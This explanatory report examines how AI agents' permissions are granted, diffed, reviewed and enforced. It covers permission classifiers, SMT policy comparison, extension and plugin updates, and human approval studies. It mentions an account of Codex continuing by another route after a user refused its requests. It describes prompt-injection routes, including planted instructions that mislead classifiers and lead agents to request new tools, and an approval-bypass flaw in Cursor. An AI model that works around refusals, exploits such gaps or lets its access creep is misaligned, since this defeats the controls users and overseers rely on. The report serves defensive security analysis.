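| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.897 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 0.842 |
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% | 0.765 |
| Standard set before the tests | None set | Below 10% | At least 0.90 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 kinds. No setting of any classifier met both parts of the standard. Making RoBERTa-large stricter raised its precision to 0.941, but it then denied a needed permission in 27% of tasks.

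The 21% figure comes from only 100 test requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 30%. Even at 14%, about one task in seven would stop for lack of a permission. If people then approved the missing permissions and the system saved their answers, the task limits would start to creep as well.

In the paper's main result, the classifier and role ceilings together removed 84.4% of the risk-weighted permissions, compared with 27.9% for role ceilings alone. Both figures are relative to an agent that holds all 15 permissions for every task, and the most dangerous permissions count three times as much as the least dangerous. The score also rises when a needed permission is wrongly removed, so a system that denied everything would score 100%.

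The classifier alone removed 84.2%. The ceilings changed the result for only two tasks, and in both they removed a permission the task needed. The rules against risky combinations removed nothing further.

This isn't a good reason to drop those layers, because all 600 requests were legitimate. Ceilings and prohibitions matter most when an attacker has misled the classifier, which, according to the paper, would grant too much if someone planted instructions in the task description. With the classifier switched off, the prohibitions reduced the risk-weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

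The labels, which a language model produced from the fictional company's policy, are another weak point. Noyan reports in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that their agreement with human review was 0.967, where 1 is perfect. That figure covers 60 of the 600 requests and was calculated after disagreements had been adjudicated, which would tend to raise it. The training and test requests also come from the same six departments, so the results don't show how the classifier would handle a new department.

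Much of the remaining error came from overly broad permissions. A quarter of the unneeded grants were for permission to read "the database", which covered both harmless tables and customer records. If a task needed one table, even a perfect classifier would have to grant it access to all of them. The paper concludes that splitting such permissions would now help more than improving the classifier.

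## What does a capability diff show, and what does it miss?

A capability diff can compare what an agent may do before and after a change, or the permissions the agent holds with the ones it has used. This helps people decide whether to add a permission like "read the database" to a template or policy, or remove it.

Let O be the set of requests that the old policy allows and N the set that the new one allows. The change then has two parts:

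- N − O, the requests it newly allows
- O − N, the requests it no longer allows

Comparing the permissions an agent holds (G) with those it has exercised (X) gives G − X, the unused permissions. An agent can't exercise a permission it doesn't hold, so this comparison can reveal surplus permissions but never missing ones. Evidence of missing permissions has to come from refused requests.

### A one-character wildcard and a forty-line rewrite

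Most software for reviewing changes shows a textual diff, which lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file. A semantic diff lists the requests that the change starts or stops allowing. A large textual diff can go with an empty semantic one, and the reverse also happens.

Suppose a rule lets the coding assistant use two issue-reading tools on one repository, and a colleague proposes this edit:

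```
- when { resource.name like "ana/website" };
+ when { resource.name like "*" };
```

The asterisk matches any text, so the rule now covers all 50 of the user's repositories. The number of tool-repository pairs rises from 2 to 100, and 96 of the 98 new pairs involve private repositories. The earlier rule against writing to private repositories doesn't block any of these pairs, because both tools only read.

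Suppose another rule lets the assistant read issues in five named repositories. A colleague splits it into five rules, one per repository, so the team can delete them separately. Each new rule takes eight lines, including a comment, a label and a blank line.

| Change | Textual diff | Pairs before | Pairs after | Newly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildcard in place of a name | 1 line replaced | 2 | 100 | 98 |
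| Five rules in place of one | 40 new lines | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A reviewer who judged by length would spend the time on the wrong change.

A policy rewrite that looks equivalent can also change who has access. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing application with one rule, which lets people view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits it into a permit for owners, a permit for image files, and a forbid for private files. The forbid rule also stops owners from viewing their own private photos, so the analysis tool reports the new version as less permissive. When the developer moves the exception for private files into the image rule, the tool proves that the revised rules are equivalent to the original.

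### How a solver finds new access

Software can't compare two policies by trying every request, because names and other text in a request can take endlessly many values. It can translate each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. It then asks a solver whether any request *r* satisfies

N(r) and not O(r).

If such a request exists, the new policy allows something the old one didn't. If the solver proves that none exists, N is contained in O and the change adds no access.

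For the wildcard edit, reading an issue in `ana/finances` satisfies the formula. For the forty-line rewrite, a request would have to involve one of the five repositories to satisfy N and none of them to fail O. This is a contradiction, so the solver can rule out every request at once. Such solvers are called SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers, and they can handle text and numbers as well as plain logic. Progent uses its solver to run the same check on each policy update during a task.

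AWS uses a system called Zelkova to run this comparison on its customers' access policies. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, a customer can compare an edited policy with its existing version or another reference policy. If Zelkova can't determine whether a statement grants new access, the check fails. A failure may therefore be a false alarm, but a pass gives high assurance that the change grants no new access. The result identifies one responsible statement at a time, so a person can inspect it.

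A check like this can be used to decide which policy changes need human review. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests that security teams automatically approve policies that pass and look more closely at those that don't. Under this approach, the forty-line rewrite would be approved automatically, while a person would review the wildcard.

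The analysis tool for Cedar asks the question in both directions and gives one of four answers:

| Does the new policy allow anything the old one denied? | Does it deny anything the old one allowed? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | More permissive |
| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

A gate against new access has to stop "incomparable" changes, which add some permissions and remove others, as well as "more permissive" ones. If someone swaps a public repository for a private one, the number of pairs stays the same, but the agent can now read something it couldn't before. The "implies" check in Cedar's command-line program tests whether one policy allows everything another does. AWS says its analysis of Cedar policies produces no false alarms, and it has proved that the translation of policies into formulas is correct.

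The choice of reference policy matters as much as the solver. A check against the previous version passes any policy that is no broader than that version, however broad it was. A check against a fixed policy that the security team controls caps the agent's grants in every later version, and a series of small additions can't move the point of comparison.

### Browser extensions that stop until the user agrees

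Chrome uses a capability diff whenever an extension, a small program added to the browser, updates itself. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, Chrome disables the extension if the new version adds a permission that triggers a warning. Chrome re-enables it only when the user accepts, so the extension can't use the new permission if the user ignores the prompt.

Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, documentation from the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that the browser decides whether an update expands an extension's access by comparing warning messages, not the permissions themselves. Some permissions that Chromium considers relatively harmless, such as storing data, have no message. Others are already covered by a message the user has accepted. For example, an extension that can read the browsing history can already work out which sites the user visits most.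 This avoids redundant prompts, but an update can add a permission without a message and the user may not notice.

When an extension updates, Chrome compares the permissions it requests with all those the user has ever granted and not revoked, including any it has since dropped. If version 1 needs a permission, version 2 drops it and version 3 needs it again, people who installed version 1 get no prompt, but people who started with version 2 do.

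A newer Chrome feature lets users choose which sites an extension may run on, and grants access to the intersection of the sites the extension requests and those the user allows. If an extension requests Google Maps and the user allows all of google.com, the extension gets only Maps. But Chrome saves the user's broader permission, so if the extension later requests another part of google.com, Chrome grants it automatically.

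Disabling the extension is a strong default, but it can lose developers users. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock describes losing the 50,000 users within a few days of an update that asked for control over website settings such as cookies and camera access. About 700 people uninstalled the extension on an average day. This gives developers a reason to request broad permissions in the first version, before they have users to lose. They can instead use Chromium's optional permissions, which the extension requests when it needs them and which never cause an update to disable it.

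The diff can also catch a developer's mistake. In *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update*, Idrees (2025) complained that Chrome had disabled an extension after an update, and said the update added no new permissions. A reply pointed out that it had added access to `http://localhost:3000/*`, an address on the user's own computer.

### Plugin updates and the code behind the manifest

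A plugin usually comes with a manifest, a file that declares its name, version and permissions. When a plugin updates, *update_diff.rs* in synaps_cli, a command-line agent program, compares the old and new manifests and lists added and removed permissions, settings, commands and hooks. A hook is a point where the agent program runs the plugin's code, such as just before each tool call.

In the program's own test, a plugin goes from version 0.1.0 to 0.2.0. The diff lists a new permission, `privacy.llm_content`, and a new hook that runs when a message is complete. Together they suggest that the plugin can now read the text passing through the model, which the new version number alone wouldn't reveal.

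But the program compares commands only by name. If an update keeps a command called "format" and changes what it runs, the diff doesn't show the change. The program also doesn't read the plugin's code, so an update that rewrote all of it but changed only the version in the manifest would produce one line, the new version number. If the version stayed the same too, the program would print "no manifest capability changes detected". That message is accurate about the manifest, but a user could easily take it to mean that the plugin behaves as before.

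A comparison of permissions would also have missed the attack on tj-actions/changed-files. To detect this kind of code change, the software has to compare fingerprints of the code as well as the declared permissions. A different fingerprint shows only that the code has changed, so someone must still find out what the new code does.

### Agents that ask to extend themselves

Some agents can propose changes to their own tools. NanoClaw, a program that runs agents in isolated containers, lets an agent request software packages or a new tool server. An administrator gets a card with the agent's name, the package list or the server's command or address, and the agent's stated reason. If the administrator approves, NanoClaw makes the change and restarts the agent. According to NanoClaw's documentation, a planted instruction would lead an agent to request this kind of expansion.

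The card identifies the source of the new tools but doesn't list the tools or what they can reach. Approving a package also doesn't fix its version, because NanoClaw rejects requests that specify one. The agent supplies the reason for the request, so a planted instruction could make it give a persuasive one. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the explanation from facts the permission system holds, such as the current task and the exact permissions requested.

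NanoClaw's gate covers some, but not all, changes that last. An agent can install a package in its temporary workspace without approval, but the package doesn't carry over to other sessions. The agent can also freely edit its memory and standing instructions, which do carry over. Those edits leave no approval trail, and the folder that holds the memory and instructions has no version history.

OpenClaw, another agent program, lets agents write "skills", which are reusable instructions for tasks they expect to repeat. A skill grants no permission by itself, so a diff of permissions would be empty, but it changes how the agent uses the permissions it has. When OpenClaw introduced its review step in June 2026, it argued that a bad answer affects one task while a bad skill can affect every later one. Its handling of these changes then moved quickly:

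| Documentation from 2026 | What happens by default when an agent changes a skill |
|---|---|
| June | The agent drafts a proposal, and a person approves it before it takes effect |
| July | The agent drafts a proposal and can apply it without a further prompt |
| September | A background review edits skills directly, without saving the earlier version |
| Latest | The change takes effect at once, and the user can restore the saved earlier version |

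In June, a proposal also included a hash of the skill it would replace. If the skill changed while the proposal was awaiting approval, the proposal became stale, so nobody could approve it based on a comparison with an outdated version.

OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* still offers a mode in which background reviews only save drafts, and it shows a draft for an existing skill as a diff. The full diff is an improvement on the July version's approval prompt, which showed the proposal's description, size and number of attached files but not the new text.

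Restoring an earlier version is convenient when a skill merely works badly, but it doesn't undo what the agent did while the bad skill was active, such as sending emails.

### When an approval outlives what it covered

An approval can also remain in force after a change that a diff would show. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asked users to approve each tool server listed in a project's configuration file. Check Point Research found that Cursor tied the approval to the entry's name. Someone who could edit the file could later change the command under that name, and Cursor would run the new command without asking again.

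*Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), an entry in the CVE Program's public catalogue of software flaws, describes CVE-2025-54136, which affected Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier and was fixed in version 1.3. An attacker needed write access to a shared repository or to the user's files, so the flaw mattered most for teams who shared projects. A textual diff of the configuration file would have shown the attacker's new command, but nothing required anyone to review it.

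Software can prevent this by storing a hash of the approved entry and asking for approval again when the hash no longer matches. However, the hash covers only the entry. If the entry starts a package by name without fixing its version, the package can change while the hash stays the same.

### Growth that no policy diff contains

An agent's authority can grow without any change to its policy or manifest. If the team accepts the wildcard edit and the user later gains a fifty-first repository, the assistant goes from 100 pairs to 102. A solver comparing the policies before and after would correctly report them as equivalent, because both allow issue reading on every repository. AWS notes that its checks consider only the information in the policies, so they can't determine, for example, whether an account belongs to a particular organisation.

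The same growth happens when a policy names a group and someone adds a repository to the group. To find it, an organisation would have to periodically recompute the full list of pairs from the current members and resources and compare it with an earlier list.

Credentials inside tools are harder to account for. Suppose an administrator replaces the fine-grained token stored in a GitHub tool server with a classic one. The agent's tools and policy stay the same, but its calls can now succeed on all 50 repositories, unless the policy engine restricts which repository each call names. Silverlock treats a remote tool server as a separate boundary, with its own access to other services. A diff shows the token change only if the organisation also records what each server's credential allows.

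### Comparing what an agent holds with what it uses

A log of past activity can show which permissions an agent hasn't needed. The answer depends on the unit of comparison. Take the assistant with the classic token, and suppose it has only ever summarised the issues in one repository:

| Unit | Held | Used | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth scopes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tools | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Tool-repository pairs | 2,000 | 2 | 1,998 |

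The assistant uses every scope it holds, so a scope-level report would show no creep, even though 99.9% of the pairs are unused.

In Silverlock's design, the Grant Review Loop checks the activity log for two patterns. If a permission goes unused across many successful runs, it proposes removing that permission from the task's template. If the same refusal keeps coinciding with failed work, and both the task's definition and the resource's owner support the request, it proposes adding the permission. Approved changes apply only to future tasks, so an agent can't use the process to widen its current task.

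Disuse is weak evidence against a permission that the agent needs only occasionally. Silverlock gives the example of a rare recovery path. If one run in 200 needs a permission, and those runs occur at random, the chance that it goes unused for *n* runs is

(1 − 1/200)^n.

After 100 runs the chance is still 61%, and it takes about 600 runs to fall below 5%. Some permissions are also needed only at certain times of year. A permission for closing the annual accounts could go unused through eleven months of daily runs, so logs from those months would not show that the agent needs it in the twelfth. Gaps in the log cause a similar error, because a permission that the agent uses only outside the monitored routes looks unused.

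Repeated refusals don't prove that an agent needs a permission either. Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. Successful use can also mislead, for example when an agent switches to a more powerful tool after a temporary error.

### Moving the baseline

Parkinson and colleagues propose a rule for turning such evidence into changes. Their agent has a small baseline of standing permissions and can take out leases, which are temporary permissions within an envelope, the outer limit set by its owner. If the agent leases the same permission in at least θ of its last *n* tasks, an audit proposes adding that permission to the baseline. If the agent doesn't use a baseline permission during a review period, the audit proposes removing it. The owner approves or rejects each proposal.

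Removing a permission is less risky here than in most systems. A permission removed from the baseline can stay in the envelope, so the agent can lease it again when a rare job needs it. A mistaken removal then usually leads to an extra request rather than a failed recovery.

Additions need more care. Suppose θ is 8 and *n* is 10, and in each of eight tasks in one week, the agent takes a 20-minute lease to write to a repository. It has held write access for at most 160 of the week's 10,080 minutes, or 1.6%. The rule would then propose giving it the permission permanently. The proposal is reasonable evidence that the work requires writing, but it provides no evidence for holding the permission during the other 98.4% of the week, when the agent doesn't need it and an attacker could use it.

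Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat the proposal as the start of a review. The new baseline must stay within the organisation's ceiling and comply with a separate policy on standing permissions, which can forbid an agent from permanently holding a permission it may safely hold for 20 minutes. They haven't tested the rule but suggest choosing θ and *n* by replaying logs of past grants. A low θ would add permissions after little evidence, while a high one would leave the agent repeatedly requesting permissions it uses in most of its tasks.

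## How reliably do people review permission requests and changes?

The audit that Parkinson and colleagues propose leaves each change to the agent's owner, so it is only as good as the owner's decisions. But "review" can mean any of four tasks, and someone may do one well and another badly:

| Task | What the person decides | What a mistaken approval leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Approving one action | May the agent run this command now? | The effects of one action |
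| Granting a standing permission | May the agent do this kind of thing from now on? | A permission that lasts until someone removes it |
| Reviewing a policy change | Should these rules replace the current ones? | Wider access for every agent the policy covers |
| Recertifying access | Should the agent keep what it already has? | Surplus permissions that last at least until the next review |

Most of the recent evidence is about people approving single actions, so it can't show whether people choose sensible standing permissions or whether a security team working at its own pace can judge a policy change.

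### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's March post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Neither post explains how Anthropic calculated its figure, so the rise may not mean that people became less careful.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may be safe. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous, someone who reads them all and refuses only those 10 still approves 99%, just one percentage point less than someone who approves everything without looking. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for routine commands, but takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex. A better test is to show people a request they should refuse.

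### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approval did no harm. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in "auto mode", a Claude Code setting in which a language model approves or blocks actions for the user.

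The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester approved | Tester blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 110 | 6 | 116 |
| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

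Testers caught only about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If each command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' drop. Differences between testers could also account for part of it, because those who click through quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

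These figures come from a company justifying a change to its own product. The testers may have been less careful than developers at work because they weren't working on their own code and had little to lose if a command destroyed it, but knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The post doesn't include examples of the dangerous commands or the number of safe ones the testers refused. Even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

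### What developers say they do

Independent surveys support the same conclusion, although they rely on self-reports. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approve seven kinds of action without close review. Of these users, 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

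Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might have explained it if heavy users both hear of more problems and click through more prompts.

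Developers who inspected code diffs were an exception, as they were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. The survey can't show whether inspecting diffs made them more careful or whether they were more careful to begin with.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said the agent's speed was pointless if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

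People therefore give some requests more attention than others. In the same survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it works only if they still read closely enough to notice unusual requests.

Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent from continuing. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set.

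People had trouble reviewing permissions before AI agents existed. Salerno and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that Android users paid limited attention to permissions and had a limited understanding of them. Salerno and colleagues also cite research showing that people pay less attention to security warnings they have seen many times.

### Classifiers in place of prompts

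Auto mode decides most actions without involving the user. Claude Code first allows edits inside the project folder and any actions, such as reading files, that are covered by its built-in list or the user's narrower rules. Everything else goes to the classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and its second stage reasons through whatever the first flagged.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This keeps the agent's arguments, and any text planted in a web page, from directly influencing its decision. Auto mode also suspends saved rules broad enough to permit any code to run, such as one that allows every Python command, which temporarily reverses some of the creep those rules cause.

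Anthropic's March post reported how often the classifier made mistakes:

| Test set | Mistake | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff | Blocking a safe call | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowing a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Allowing a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

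The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not asked it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The August study suggests that few people review so carefully. But the study's "clearly dangerous" commands were probably easier to judge than these 52 actions, whose danger often depended on what the user had meant.

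The other comparisons in the August post are harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June that its safety monitoring had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode. If they prefer manual approval for riskier work, that could produce such a gap even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

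Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test attacks that plant instructions in what the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks switched off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves, and the test is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. A reviewing model made a much larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review.

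In another exercise, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, although its study gives little reason to expect them to catch a dangerous command.

A classifier, unlike a deterministic policy engine, makes a judgement each time, and users may not know it has done so. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems and also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The agents tended either to interrupt the user often or to leave decisions to a model that the user could barely control.

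With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", the researchers saw it create an email draft without asking. They could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. Codex made its automatic review an explicit option, but users had to turn it on for every tool in a session or for none.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. A plan shows how the steps fit together, and it arrives before the work starts, when the user has the goal in mind and can easily change course. A permission prompt interrupts the work to show a single command, often one of dozens that day, and refusing it may stall the task.

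Judging a plan also takes skills that developers use every day. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65% mentioned a misunderstood task or wrong direction, and 54% mentioned a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

The 39% is evidence that users engage with plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones. Users may reject a plan because its design is clumsy, and Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous plans they approved. A plan may also leave out a command that later does damage.

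An experiment gives more direct evidence that review can work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 proposed actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. Thirty-four of the participants decided on every action separately, and they blocked 60% of the excess actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones.

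They also distinguished between the excess actions. Most (88%) let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Each prompt described the action in plain language, and the whole session took about 11 minutes, so they had little time to get tired. The 60% isn't directly comparable with the testers' 13.6%, because a sensible user might welcome some of the excess actions, such as the call to the airport.

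### Granting a standing permission

Yan mainly asked whether people do better when they set rules in advance. Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. In a third group, a model approved some actions and referred the others, including all seven excess ones, to the participant.

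| Design | Participants | Excess actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model approves or refers | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The group with rules blocked the fewest excess actions, mainly because its members approved most of them when asked. They wrote few permissive rules, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Each of the 35 people faced seven excess actions, making 245 cases. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133.

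That is an approval rate of 67%, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. The experiment doesn't establish why. People strongly opposed to an action could rule it out with "never", which would leave more willing people to answer the prompts about it. But this can't explain why the rules blocked fewer excess actions overall.

Yan later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, so not everyone in the comparison was randomly assigned. The difference between that group and the one with model review was also not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

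Developers who face prompts all day are more willing to make standing decisions about permissions, usually to allow more. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because an interpreter can run almost any code. It also found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts disabled.

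Yan's participants wrote their rules before seeing the agent's requests. A rule that a developer writes to stop permission prompts is weaker evidence of a considered choice than theirs.

### Predicting what a user would approve

Software could instead learn from people's earlier answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share with tools for tasks such as booking travel or filing taxes. Participants could agree or refuse, permanently or once. The researchers then built a system to predict a user's answers with a language model that received the user's earlier ones. A second component used the answers of people who had responded similarly.

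The system predicted 85.1% of the permanent answers correctly. When it answered only with high confidence, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of requests. Out of 10,000 requests, it would decide 2,590, get about 145 of those wrong and leave 7,410 to the user.

Participants agreed to 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data, so a system that always predicted "share" would have been right about 69% of the time. The researchers' system did slightly worse, at 66.9%, when it had none of the user's earlier answers. The data also excluded all one-off answers, which probably include many of the cases people found hardest to decide.

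"Accuracy" here means agreement with the user, whose own answers may be poor. In a quarter of the permission questions, the researchers included data that the task didn't need. Participants agreed to share such data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time even when they had judged it unnecessary. A system that copied them perfectly would share the same unneeded data. Salerno and colleagues warn of a similar problem when systems learn from everyday use, because repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference.

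### Reviewing a policy change

There is much less evidence about how reliably people review policy changes. Nobody appears to have planted an excessive permission in a policy edit and counted how many reviewers noticed it.

*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) comes closest to measuring how well people review permission changes. It recruited 41 graduate students and software engineers to test whether software that summarises an AWS access policy helps people audit it more accurately and quickly than reading the raw text. They rated their experience with AWS's access system at about 3 out of 5. But understanding an existing policy is a different task from judging what an edit adds to it.

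Teams often keep policies in files and review edits to them like code, so research on code review offers indirect evidence. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Breaking a change into smaller pieces might help with the first difficulty but not the second, because even a one-character edit can look harmless, as the wildcard in the earlier example did.

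A policy reviewer has some advantages over a developer supervising an agent. Policy changes usually arrive less often than permission prompts, the reviewer can spend longer on each one, and a solver can first identify what the change newly allows. The low catch rate among Anthropic's testers therefore doesn't apply directly to policy reviewers.

### Recertifying existing access

Recertification is the periodic check that people still need the access they hold. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed IT professionals about this work and identified difficulties including its scale and technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. The researchers concluded that a reviewer needs to know about the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the policy.

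They then designed an interface called AuthzMap and compared it with two that represented current practice. LERSSE's *Improving Access Review with AuthzMap*, a summary from the researchers' laboratory, reports that AuthzMap made reviews more efficient in most scenarios. Faster reviews aren't necessarily more accurate, and the study, done long before today's AI agents, was about access within organisations.

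Agents could make the problem of scale worse. Suppose an organisation has 30 agents, each with the 76 permissions that one agent in the earlier growth model held after two years. A quarterly review would involve 30 × 76 = 2,280 decisions, which would take nearly 13 hours at 20 seconds each. Twenty seconds is long enough to read a permission's name, but probably not to find out whether a yearly job depends on it.

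Reviewers also need records of what the agent has done. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so many of the others may be unable to compare the permissions they granted with those the agent used. Salerno and colleagues found that 58% of respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs.

Even when a reviewer finds an unnecessary permission, the software may offer no way to remove it. Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could not use the app to revoke its access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but old sessions still had it when reopened. Only six of the 21 proposed systems in their survey clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it.

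## What is lost when review replaces enforcement?

If an organisation has people approve every change to an agent's permissions, then lets the agent use whatever they have approved, the only enforced limit is A, the agent's grants. A policy engine may still refuse everything outside A, but each mistaken approval widens A. The user's rights, the task's mandate and the organisation's ceiling no longer limit the agent independently.

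### A chance of catching each mistake

If a ceiling excludes a permission, an enforcement point refuses it every time, even after someone has granted it by mistake. A reviewer catches a bad change only some of the time. Suppose a reviewer catches each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* bad changes gets through is

1 − p^n.

A reviewer who catches 90% of bad permission grants and faces 20 of them over several years has an 88% chance of approving at least one. The agent can then use that permission in every later action until someone removes it.

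Suppose people propose 100 excessive permission changes, 80 of which would exceed the organisation's ceiling. The first row below is only an illustration, because its 13.6% comes from Anthropic's tester study, which concerned single commands rather than permission changes.

| Share that reviewers catch | Get through review alone | Get through the ceiling alone | Get through both |
|---|---|---|---|
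| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 86 | 20 | 17 |
| 60% (Yan's participants, also judging single actions) | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| 90% (assumed) | 10 | 20 | 2 |

Review alone does better than this ceiling alone only if reviewers catch more than 80% of the changes. The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the ceiling refuses 80 of the 100 changes. A loose ceiling that refused only 10 would leave 90 for the reviewers. The last column also assumes that reviewers judge the remaining 20 as well as they judged all 100. Changes that stay inside a ceiling are probably less blatant and harder to catch, although reviewers would have fewer to read.

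### Decisions that nobody reopens

In March, a manager approves an agent to read the hiring folder on behalf of Priya, who is recruiting for the team. In April, Priya moves to sales. The approval was right when the manager gave it, and its record doesn't change when she moves. If the system checks Priya's own rights at each call, the agent loses access to the folder when she does. If the system relies only on the approval, the agent can still read the folder for her until someone reviews the grant.

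Suppose reviews take place every *T* days, a permission becomes unnecessary at a random moment between two of them, and each review removes it with probability *c*. On average, the permission then outlives its purpose by

T(1/c − 1/2) days.

With reviews every 90 days, an excess permission stays in place for an average of 45 days even if the reviewers never miss anything. If they miss half of the excess permissions at each review, the average is 135 days.

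The end of a task is easier to overlook than a change of role, because it may not be recorded in any personnel system. If the mandate has an expiry date, the access ends then even if nobody notices that the task is over.

### Growth with nothing to approve

Suppose an agent has permission to read a shared folder, and a colleague saves the payroll spreadsheet there. The agent can now read everyone's salary. No permission has changed, so no one receives a request to review. New repositories and replaced credentials also expand an agent's access in ways that policy diffs miss.

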